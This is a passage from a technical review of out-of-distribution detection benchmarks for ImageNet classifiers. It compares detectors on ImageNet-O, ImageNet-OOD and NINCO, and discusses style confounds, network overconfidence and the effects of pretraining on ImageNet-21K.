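| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

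ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, which comes from Flickr, but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beats MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, and Mahalanobis trails it by 15.

One possible reason is that OpenImage-O appears to have more images in unfamiliar styles than ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that look like textures. ASH-B flagged images that contain text.

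The last two columns use the same images but different definitions of success. In new-class detection, the detector should accept every image of a known class and reject the rest. In failure detection, it should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly. The detector should therefore accept a misclassified photograph of a known dog breed in new-class detection but reject it in failure detection.

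MSP is the best detector of failures in the table, although MaxLogit is slightly better at finding new classes. The AUROC for new classes is a weighted average, where a is the classifier's accuracy on ID images:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID vs. OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID vs. OOD)

Yang and colleagues report both parts, as well as how well each detector separates correct predictions from mistakes:

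| Comparison | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID vs. OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified ID vs. OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correct ID vs. misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 77% accuracy, switching from MSP to MaxLogit loses about 0.5 points on correctly classified images and gains about 1.6 points on misclassified ones. MaxLogit's advantage comes entirely from accepting images that the classifier gets wrong. Accepting those images is useful to someone collecting examples of new classes but a drawback in a safety filter.

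Sensitivity to style also makes detectors reject more images that the classifier labels correctly. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP rejects 18% of the correctly labeled ordinary ImageNet photographs and 42% of the correctly labeled renditions in ImageNet-R. ViM rejects 22% and 69%, respectively.

### Three objections

Difficulty could also explain the lost gains. ImageNet-OOD consists of siblings of known classes, so its objects may be harder to tell from known ones than OpenImage-O's are. MSP scores 4.8 points lower on it, and newer detectors usually gain less on hard OOD sets. The table alone is not enough to separate this effect from that of removing style cues. The tests with ImageNet-R and the ostrich are better evidence about style because they do not depend on how hard the new classes are.

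The two sets also differ in content, since ImageNet-1K has many animals and ImageNet-OOD has none. Part of a detector's score may therefore reflect how it handles fur, grass or similar breeds. Untrained networks score near chance, which suggests that this imbalance leaves no strong low-level cue. Researchers could check further by removing animals from the ID set and rerunning the test, which would require no new images.

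The most important objection for ImageNet-O is that its photographs also passed a confidence filter. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers may rely too heavily on color and texture. They were describing ImageNet-A but thought some of the same weaknesses might explain the poor results on ImageNet-O. If so, the filter would favor photographs whose colors and textures resemble those of a known class. For example, a printed circuit that the ResNet-50 classified as a doormat may have a flat, repeating pattern.

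Such a filter could make some images look more like ImageNet-1K and still leave the set with too many patterned images. Because ViM tends to flag textures, this might partly explain its high score on ImageNet-O. The similar average residuals of ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O suggest that the effect is modest, but OpenImage-O may also have too many texture-like images.

Resolution is another possible cue. A classifier's software has to enlarge very small images, such as the 1.14 kB one of a manta ray. This makes them blurry, and even untrained networks can detect blur. No one has published a count of such small images.

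### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* questions whether even ImageNet-OOD is matched closely enough, because ImageNet-OOD's images did not go through the ImageNet-1K selection process. The paper instead draws its test set from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which did. An earlier project had relabeled these photographs and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Annotators confirmed that 655 of the 2,597 show an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a different fish, the Denison barb.

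Feature-based detectors did well on this closely matched set. A version of Mahalanobis was the best of 21 detectors on six of eight networks, including ResNet-50. The winning versions first rescale every feature vector to the same length, so the poor result on ImageNet-OOD may reflect a weakness of the original Mahalanobis score rather than of feature-based detection in general. But the advantage was small. On ResNet-50, the best detector had an FPR95 of 80.2%, 2.1 points better than the runner-up, and the sampling error with 655 images is about 1.6 points.

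*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that detectors mix up different kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10, several detectors separated ID images well from both altered images and new classes, but their scores for the different kinds of OOD image overlapped heavily. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, any single score gives identical results for some distributions that differ. The proof shows only that such distributions exist, so it does not mean that every score must confuse new objects with new styles.

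Training can make the problem worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) applied Outlier Exposure to a ResNet-18. The network got better at detecting most sets of new classes but worse at classifying known classes under covariate shift.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detectors should catch covariate shift too, because a change of style or image quality can also make a classifier unreliable. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, take a middle position close to failure detection and ask whether a shift affects the particular model in use. When they moved the data in different directions in a simple experiment, the model's error depended strongly on the direction, while a score based only on how unusual the data were hardly changed. Both positions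 are reasonable for a deployed system, but a benchmark for new classes has to keep style constant, or its scores will mix the ability to detect new classes with the ability to detect changes of style.

Researchers disagree on how to describe ImageNet-O. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having considerable covariate shift. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls ImageNet-O far-OOD. If both are right, ImageNet-O has considerable covariate shift, which its source was supposed to prevent.

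*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by splitting one dataset's classes into ID and OOD groups. This works well for models that receive the ID class names as text, but an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier would need retraining because it has already learned both groups.

### Checks for a new benchmark

A builder who uses a ready-made classifier can still test the match directly. The right baseline is a pair of image sets that differ in their classes but not in their source. To create one, the builder can split ImageNet-1K's classes at random into two groups and draw as many images from each as the benchmark has on its OOD and ID sides. Repeating this 100 times shows how much each measurement varies when only the classes change. The benchmark should fall within that range on the following checks:

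1. **File properties.** Compare image dimensions, file sizes and compression settings, both in the original files and after the classifier's own resizing.
2. **Single statistics.** Use average color, contrast, total variation and compressed size as detectors, one at a time, and compute each one's AUROC.
3. **Untrained networks.** Run several detectors on at least five sets of random weights, and treat AUROCs well below 50% as seriously as those well above it.
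4. **A classifier for the two sets.** Train a small model to tell OOD from ID images using only low-level measurements. With the full images it could succeed by recognizing objects.
5. **Feature distances.** Compute Kernel Inception Distance with features from CLIP or an untrained network instead of Inception-V3.

Bischoff and colleagues show why one check is not enough. A classifier with too little data or capacity can stay at 50% accuracy even when two sets differ, while a powerful one can approach 100% because of differences too small to matter. Which generated images came out closest to real ones also depended on the distance measure used.

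How far a statistic's AUROC is from 50% matters more than whether the difference is statistically significant. With 2,000 OOD and 10,000 ID images, a detector that guesses at random would score between about 48.6% and 51.4% in 95% of tests. A color statistic that reaches 53% is therefore a real cue, but it cannot explain a detector's score of 80%, whereas one that reaches 75% could explain much of it.

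If a check fails, the builder can repeat it on a random sample of the source pool, on the images that passed the confidence filter and on the final set. A gap already present in the pool points to the source, and one that appears later points to the filter or to the people who made the final selection. The builder can then rerun the detectors on a subset of images in which the cue is balanced. If ViM's lead over MSP disappears there, the cue probably produced it.

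Whole-image averages can miss a cue that matters only in part of the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labeled the colors of foreign marks in 11,355 images from three public datasets. When marks were hard to detect, detectors typically did better if the marks' color was similar to that of the region the classifier relies on. The researchers also changed the marks' colors to rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

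A benchmark builder can do the same with a suspected cue, for example by converting both sets to grayscale. But some cues are part of the object. People also find verdigris harder to recognize in a grayscale photograph, so a lower score on the grayscale version would not prove that the original test was unfair.

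## What the results show about overconfidence

ImageNet-O guarantees only that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, because the dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Some of those photographs show known objects, so not every confident prediction is clearly wrong, but labeling the surface of a star a jellyfish is. Finding out whether other networks make the same errors requires testing them, and measuring how often such errors occur requires different data.

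### Scores of the original models

Hendrycks and colleagues tested 25 networks with MSP, along with two versions of ResNet-50 that had an extra output branch. They scored each by AUPR, for which chance is 16.67%, and the plain ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. This ResNet-50 was evidently not the filter network, because its 2.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A matches that of a ResNet-50 the team had trained from scratch. Its score, like the others, therefore measures how well the photographs' difficulty carries over to a new network.

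The table shows AUPR for five designs, each in three sizes. Res2Net is a variant of ResNet that processes features at several scales within each block. The last column gives the largest network's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

| Design | Small | Medium | Large | ImageNet-A accuracy (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (50, 101 and 152 layers) | 16.2% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| ResNet with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 17.5% | 17.9% | 18.7% | 9.4% |
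| ResNeXt | 17.6% | 19.6% | 20.5% | 10.2% |
| Res2Net | 19.5% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| DeiT (tiny, small and base) | 17.4% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 28.2% |

Larger networks did better within every design. AlexNet, a much older network, had an AUPR of 15.4%, and the small networks SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 had 15.3% and 15.2%. DeiT-base had the best score, but it was only about a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

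Differences of one or two points in AUPR mean more here than they seem to, because even a detector that flagged all 10,000 ID images before any ImageNet-O photograph would score about 8.8%. If the confidence scores for ID and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, AlexNet's AUPR corresponds to an AUROC of about 47% and DeiT-base's to about 63%. On the unfiltered ImageNet-OOD, MSP averaged an AUROC of 79.8% across 13 convolutional networks. The two tests use different ID images, but a gap this large is good evidence that photographs chosen to fool one ResNet-50 are also unusually hard for other networks.

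The results are weaker evidence that the other networks are overconfident. AUPR depends only on how a network ranks the images, so a network scores at chance if it is very confident about both known and unknown classes or if it is unsure about both. AlexNet is much less accurate than modern networks, and its low score may partly reflect low confidence in photographs of known classes. The published table does not report average confidence, which could distinguish these cases. It also does not show whether the networks chose the same wrong class. Some of their agreement must come from photographs that do contain a known object.

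### Methods that did not help

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several ways of raising the scores. One of them, MaxLogit, made little difference, lowering the AUPR of DenseNet-121 from 16.1% to 15.8% and raising that of the largest ResNeXt from 20.5% to 20.6%.

A confidence branch is a second output that learns to estimate the network's reliability. A ResNet trained from scratch with this branch scored 14.3%, about two points below MSP. Rotation prediction adds a training task, recognizing how far an image has been rotated. Earlier work had found that it helps with unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones, but ResNet-50's AUPR stayed at 16.2%.

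The team also pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a scene dataset, before fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K. Earlier research had found that scene classifiers have more units that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures, so their mistakes might differ from those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The fine-tuned network had an AUPR of 14.9%, lower than without the Places365 pretraining. This suggests that the errors don't depend on one particular starting point, although fine-tuning may have replaced many of the features learned from scenes.

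Altering the training images, such as by blending two of them or covering part of one, "hardly" helped either, but the paper gives no ImageNet-O scores for these experiments. The team did not test ODIN because its settings require tuning on OOD images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the score, but that dataset includes the ImageNet-O photographs.

These experiments did not test feature-based detectors such as Residual, which Wang and colleagues later found to do far better on ImageNet-O. The low scores therefore reflect the networks' confidence, and the networks' features may contain useful information that the confidence score misses.

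### How common are confident errors?

ImageNet-O cannot show how common confident errors are, because the team did not publish the number of candidates. Even if the ResNet-50 were confidently wrong about only one unfamiliar photograph in 1,000, the source pool would contain about 13,000 candidates, more than enough for the 2,000 images in the dataset.

Unfiltered images give a better measure of overconfidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, the texture set and the iNaturalist species. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 77.4%.

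Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, report a similar rate for NINCO, their set of 5,879 photographs from 64 classes. They inspected every photograph for known objects. A ResNet-50 with MSP accepted 72.4% of the photographs in an average class. They looked for challenging classes, so this figure too is probably higher than it would be for a random selection of unfamiliar objects. Even the best detector for ResNet-50 accepted about 80% of the unfamiliar objects on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

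However, a classifier can accept an image without being confident about it. Many photographs of known classes get low confidence, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be lenient. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, an MSP of 38% was enough for acceptance with either network. Li and colleagues describe the accepted images as misclassified because of low uncertainty, but the uncertainty is low only relative to this threshold. The rates show that confidence scores for known and unknown classes overlap a great deal, but not that classifiers often give unfamiliar objects 99% confidence, as in the two examples that open the ImageNet-O paper.

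Average confidence is a more direct measure. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured it for networks trained on small images and tested on four other datasets. These older networks' results may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers, but the table shows how confident a network could be on unfiltered images.

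| Training data | Accuracy on known classes | Average confidence, known classes | Average confidence, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.5% | 98.0% | 72–73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 94.9% | 74–80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 75.1% | 53–59% |

A network with no preference among CIFAR-10's ten classes would have 10% confidence, so an average of 74% is far too high, though it is still well below the network's average for known classes. Researchers could measure how common extreme errors are by counting the images in an unfiltered set like ImageNet-OOD that get more than 90% or 99% confidence.

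### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar object

The simplest explanation for this overconfidence, that softmax has no "none of these" option, does not explain why one class gets nearly all of the probability. A classifier with 1,000 classes could give each of them 0.1%, which would clearly show that it recognized nothing. Something in the network has to make one logit much larger than the rest.

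Adding the missing option is also hard, because the network needs training examples for it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unseen" class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence is unavoidable far from the training data for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with straight edges, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

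The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit grows or shrinks at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same rate, the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 100%.

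For example, suppose two classes have logits 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 10 the logits are 4 and 3, so the first class has a probability of 73%. At α = 30 they are 10 and 5, and the probability is 99.3%. At α = 50 it is 99.99%, although scaling up the input adds no evidence for either class.

Softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance from the training examples and approach zero far from them. The same softmax then assigns nearly equal confidence to all classes.

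The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because their pixel values have a maximum and they cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Scaling can still produce high confidence within the valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, typically by a factor of about eight, until a CIFAR-10 network had 99.9% confidence in it. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the network still had more than 95% confidence in 99.9% of the resulting images. But these images are harsh noise patterns, whereas ImageNet-O consists of ordinary photographs from the same source as the training data. The theorem also does not cover DeiT, which is not a ReLU network but scores low on ImageNet-O too.

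An experiment in the same paper suggests that errors on ordinary photographs need a separate explanation. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have equal confidence in all classes when given noise. To make the training more effective, they searched around each noise image for the variation that gave the highest confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this changed the average confidence as follows:

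| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

The method eliminated overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, but made no difference on photographs of objects or rooms. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall.

Other methods, such as Outlier Exposure, replace noise with images closer to real photographs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that researchers usually choose these images by rules of thumb, which can miss the ambiguous cases where overconfidence is most likely.

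For ordinary photographs, the most plausible explanation is that networks rely on colors, textures and backgrounds that an unfamiliar object can share with a known class. Hendrycks and colleagues give many examples, though all come from ImageNet-A, where the objects belong to known classes:

- Networks tended to associate metal with sundials, and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, a long-legged relative of spiders.
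- They also associated backgrounds with objects, such as snow with shovels, wood with nails and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.
- One photograph got a confident prediction of "banana", but the network classified it correctly after the team changed its colors.
- Pictures of the same swimming alligator produced predictions as different as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The verdigris example fits the team's suggestion that some of these failures also affect ImageNet-O, since an irregular surface could resemble a jigsaw puzzle. But any set of thousands of errors will include some that fit. A proper test would change the color, texture and background of ImageNet-O photographs separately and measure whether confidence falls.

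One result suggests that texture is not a complete explanation. Earlier researchers tried to make networks rely less on texture by giving the training images the textures of paintings. This greatly improved accuracy on artificially corrupted images, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Either texture is not the main problem in ImageNet-A, or this training does not remove the kind of texture cue that matters there.

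### Calibration on known classes

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should correctly classify 60% of the images to which it gives 60% confidence. The CIFAR-100 network in the earlier table is poorly calibrated, since its average confidence on known classes is about seven percentage points above its accuracy.

Good calibration on known classes does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence on 10,000 in-distribution images. Suppose it then classifies 2,000 images from unknown classes, also with 80% average confidence. It gets all of these wrong because none of its labels fits, so its accuracy on the combined set is 66.7% while its average confidence is still 80%.

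The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a fixed number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on known classes. Hein and colleagues point out that this cannot solve the problem their theorem describes. Halving the growth rate of every logit only doubles the distance at which confidence reaches a given level.

The calibration results in *Natural Adversarial Examples* cover only ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation, by the gap between confidence and accuracy and by accuracy on the images each network was most confident about. Both measures require images that the classifier could get right. On a correctly labeled OOD image, every answer is wrong, so the calibration gap equals the confidence.

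### Fur seals and donuts

Some confident answers about unknown classes are more reasonable than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues give results for each NINCO class separately, so readers can see which kinds of objects cause trouble. The table shows how often their best detector accepted images from five difficult classes, again with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The detector combines a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis score, so these rates are based on similarity in the network's features instead of softmax confidence.

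| Unknown class | Known class it resembles | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the seal and the spider hard for people too, but the foods fairly obvious. They also compared the transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. ConvNeXt rarely did better on the classes the transformer did badly on, and it failed on some others, such as the long-tailed silverfish. No single network's errors decided which photographs went into NINCO, so the overlap is evidence that models share errors even without adversarial filtration.

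The fur seal photographs contain enough information to distinguish the animal from a sea lion. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", labeled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. A network trained on the 1,000-class labels did not have to learn this difference, because calling both animals "sea lion" would not have lowered its accuracy.

Whether the resulting confidence is a fault depends on what the class names mean to the user. "Sea lion" is a helpful label for a fur seal in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it is a serious error in a survey of endangered species, where the system should pass the photograph to a biologist. Similarly, a shop that bills customers by camera would need a warning when a donut is labeled as a bagel, but a search engine for pictures of food might not. Calling a photosphere a jellyfish is unreasonable under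 any similar reading of the class names.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ImageNet-A classes so that errors would be ones people consider egregious. They argued that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more than mixing up two breeds of terrier. For ImageNet-O, they present the resemblance between *Tyrannosaurus rex* and triceratops as an advantage, because it keeps the OOD images close to the training data. The AUPR on ImageNet-O counts egregious and understandable errors equally. A score for each class, as in NINCO, would let users decide which errors matter to them.

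### Is confidence the wrong measure of novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules cannot solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns which features distinguish the known classes from one another. Its confidence therefore measures how clearly an image fits one known class better than the rest, not whether the image shows something new. They identify cases where a classifier is confident about something new and cases where it is uncertain about a known class.

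A classifier can assign low confidence to a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. Confidence-based detectors distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

A classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar image if the image happens to have the features that separate two known classes. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, it confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence was so similar for dogs and real trucks that no threshold could have separated them.

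A network's features do not always help to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training did not require features that distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much information is missing by training a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have examples of the OOD images in advance. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of 100%, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might use the same features to find differences that a linear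 one misses.

The model's features contain some of the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but it is hard to isolate. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD set, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and on the iNaturalist species. There is no obvious way to choose the directions without knowing in advance what kind of OOD inputs will appear.

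They also reject Bayesian methods and ensembles as a general solution. These methods measure uncertainty by how much the network's predictions might change with more training data, so the uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. If it measured novelty, then no image would be novel to a network trained on enough photographs of cats and dogs, even an image of something else.

The argument convincingly explains why confidence can fail, but it does not establish how often this happens. Several of the clearest examples use networks with only two or three classes. A network that has to separate 1,000 classes needs many more features, and an unfamiliar object is less likely to match one class on all of them. MSP also does far better than chance on ImageNet-OOD, which it could not do if confidence were unrelated to novelty. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps.

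MSP performed best in the failure-detection tests by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that confidence may also be the right measure for someone who mainly wants to avoid acting on wrong answers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) partly challenge the claim that a detector cannot be chosen well without seeing OOD data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, they measured how tightly each class clusters in a network's features and how the classes are arranged. They used only these measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for each network. They developed the method on one network design and tested it on another. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice.

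This figure assumes that the user picks the best detector from the shortlist, which would still require some knowledge of the OOD images. The tests also used mostly small images. Choosing well among existing detectors does not help if none of them can detect the relevant difference. The study still weakens the case that training data offer no guidance, especially since removing minor feature directions, chosen using only training images, improved many detectors on convolutional networks.

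In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a classifier trained with OOD examples separated in-distribution from OOD data with AUROCs of 87% to 100% in 19 tests on documents, text and small images. Detectors without such examples did worse. Li and colleagues found the same gap between an oracle and a real detector.

But one failure had a simpler cause. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6% when memos served as the OOD class, because the classifier had been trained on memos and they were still among the detector's examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

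A similar problem affects one example in the original argument. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" category of the texture set, and present this as overconfidence about OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already pointed out that the stripes often belong to a zebra, which is an ImageNet-1K class.

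## Testing models pretrained on more than ImageNet

Many current classifiers learn from a larger dataset (pretraining) before they learn the 1,000 ImageNet classes (fine-tuning). One such dataset, ImageNet-21K, contains every ImageNet-O photograph together with its label. A network pretrained on it could have learned what verdigris looks like from the same photograph later used to test how it handles unfamiliar classes.

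Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest training only on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and write that the dataset "becomes trivial" for models trained on ImageNet-21K. It still looked hard in their own experiment. When they pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K, its AUPR rose from 16.2% to 21.9%, where chance is 16.67%. Larger models trained without extra data, such as the biggest Res2Net and DeiT, scored higher. The team discounted even this small gain because ImageNet-21K overlaps with ImageNet-O.

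### A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Wang and colleagues report much higher scores for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with the same two training stages. Its AUROC on ImageNet-O was 81.9% with MSP and 92.6% with ViM. The ResNet-50 result uses a different metric, and its ID images cover 200 classes instead of all 1,000. If the confidence scores of ID and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, the ResNet-50's AUPR of 21.9% corresponds to an AUROC of about 59%, still far below ViT-B/16's 81.9% with the same detector.

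Fine-tuning explains why neither score is close to 100%. A classifier with all 21,000 classes could label a star's surface "photosphere", and a detector would only have to check whether that label is one of the 1,000 known classes. Fine-tuning replaces this output layer with one for only those 1,000 classes. The network then retains what it learned about photospheres only in its features, which MSP does not use directly.

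The next table compares the transformer with BiT, which had no pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K. The last two columns give the transformer's lead over BiT in AUROC points.

| Detector | BiT, ImageNet-O | ViT, ImageNet-O | Lead on ImageNet-O | Lead on OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1% | 81.9% | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| Energy | 63.6% | 90.5% | 26.9 | 12.3 |
| ViM | 83.9% | 92.6% | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.4% | 92.8% | 12.4 | 14.4 |
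| Residual | 81.6% | 88.2% | 6.7 | 12.1 |

OpenImage-O, unlike ImageNet-O, does not come from ImageNet-21K. If the transformer did well mainly because it had seen the test photographs, its lead should be larger on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O with every detector, but with Mahalanobis and Residual it is smaller. The ResNet-50 filter can explain the large leads with MSP and Energy, because it handicapped BiT, a ResNet variant, on those scores. This is fairly good evidence that memorized photographs are not the main cause. Having seen the same classes may still have helped the transformer, because many objects in OpenImage-O also have a label in ImageNet-21K.

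The transformer's best score is also suspiciously high. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 20.2% of ImageNet-O photographs show a known object. Suppose a detector recognized every truly unfamiliar photograph and treated the contaminated ones like any other ID image. Its AUROC would be

79.8% × 1 + 20.2% × 0.5 = 89.9%

The estimate comes from 400 photographs, so the true figure could be as high as about 92%. The transformer scored 92.8% with Mahalanobis, so it almost certainly ranked many of the contaminated photographs as unusual. Some of them probably are unusual, for example because the known object is small or partly hidden. But pretraining may also have helped the transformer reproduce ImageNet-O's labels even where they are questionable. For example, ImageNet-21K has a separate label for "pickle", which overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class "cucumber", and a network pretrained on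 those labels has learned to separate the two.

### Pretraining gains on NINCO

NINCO gives a cleaner comparison because only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several model designs with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the classes (lower is better).

| Network | MSP, ImageNet-1K only | MSP, pretrained | Best detector, ImageNet-1K only | Best detector, pretrained |
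|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| Swin V2-B | 69.9% | 51.1% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| BiT | 78.8% | 67.8% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 45.4% |
| DeiT III-B | 67.3% | 61.8% | 56.9% | 47.7% |

Pretraining helped every network. Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy on the known classes, which tends to improve MSP. Accuracy can't be the whole cause, because EfficientNetV2-M gained only half a percentage point of accuracy while its FPR95 with MSP fell by 14.6 points.

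The best detector in every row uses the network's features. Choosing it after seeing the results makes all the figures in the last two columns look better than they should. For BiT, pretraining lowered FPR95 by 11.0 points with MSP and by 23.4 points with the best detector. The ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-O may have been small because Hendrycks and colleagues scored it only with MSP, which would have missed most of an improvement in the features.

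The transformer's advantage seems to come more from its pretraining than from its design. Without pretraining, ViT-B's best FPR95 is 57.1%, not far below a ResNet-50's 62.1%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers when all the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### Does it matter which classes the network has seen?

Almost all of NINCO's photographs come from outside ImageNet-21K, but 55 of its 64 classes also occur there. If pretraining helps because the network has already learned the "unknown" classes, it should help more on these 55 than on the other nine. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two groups in an appendix and saw no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped.

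Their tables contain seven matched pairs of networks, counting two versions of DeiT III at different image sizes. Averaging over the pairs gives a more complicated answer than theirs:

| Detector | Drop in FPR95, 55 overlapping classes | Drop in FPR95, other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

With MSP, all seven networks gained more on the overlapping classes, as one would expect if familiarity with a class helps. With Mahalanobis, six of the seven gained more on the classes that ImageNet-21K lacks. The exception was ViT-B, which produced the best score on NINCO and gained 34 points on the overlapping classes and 25 on the others.

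Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that the two groups differ in difficulty as well as size. Still, the large Mahalanobis gains on the nine classes are hard to attribute to leakage. Pretraining on many classes probably gives a network more detailed features, which also help with objects absent from its training data. A pretrained network's benchmark score combines this benefit with any advantage from having trained on the test classes, and a test whose photographs come from ImageNet-21K cannot separate the two.

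Pretraining on more data can raise a model's accuracy without improving its out-of-distribution detection. EfficientNet-B7 trained only on ImageNet-1K reached a best FPR95 of 53.7% on NINCO. A version also trained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images, had higher accuracy but a slightly worse best FPR95 of 55.7%.

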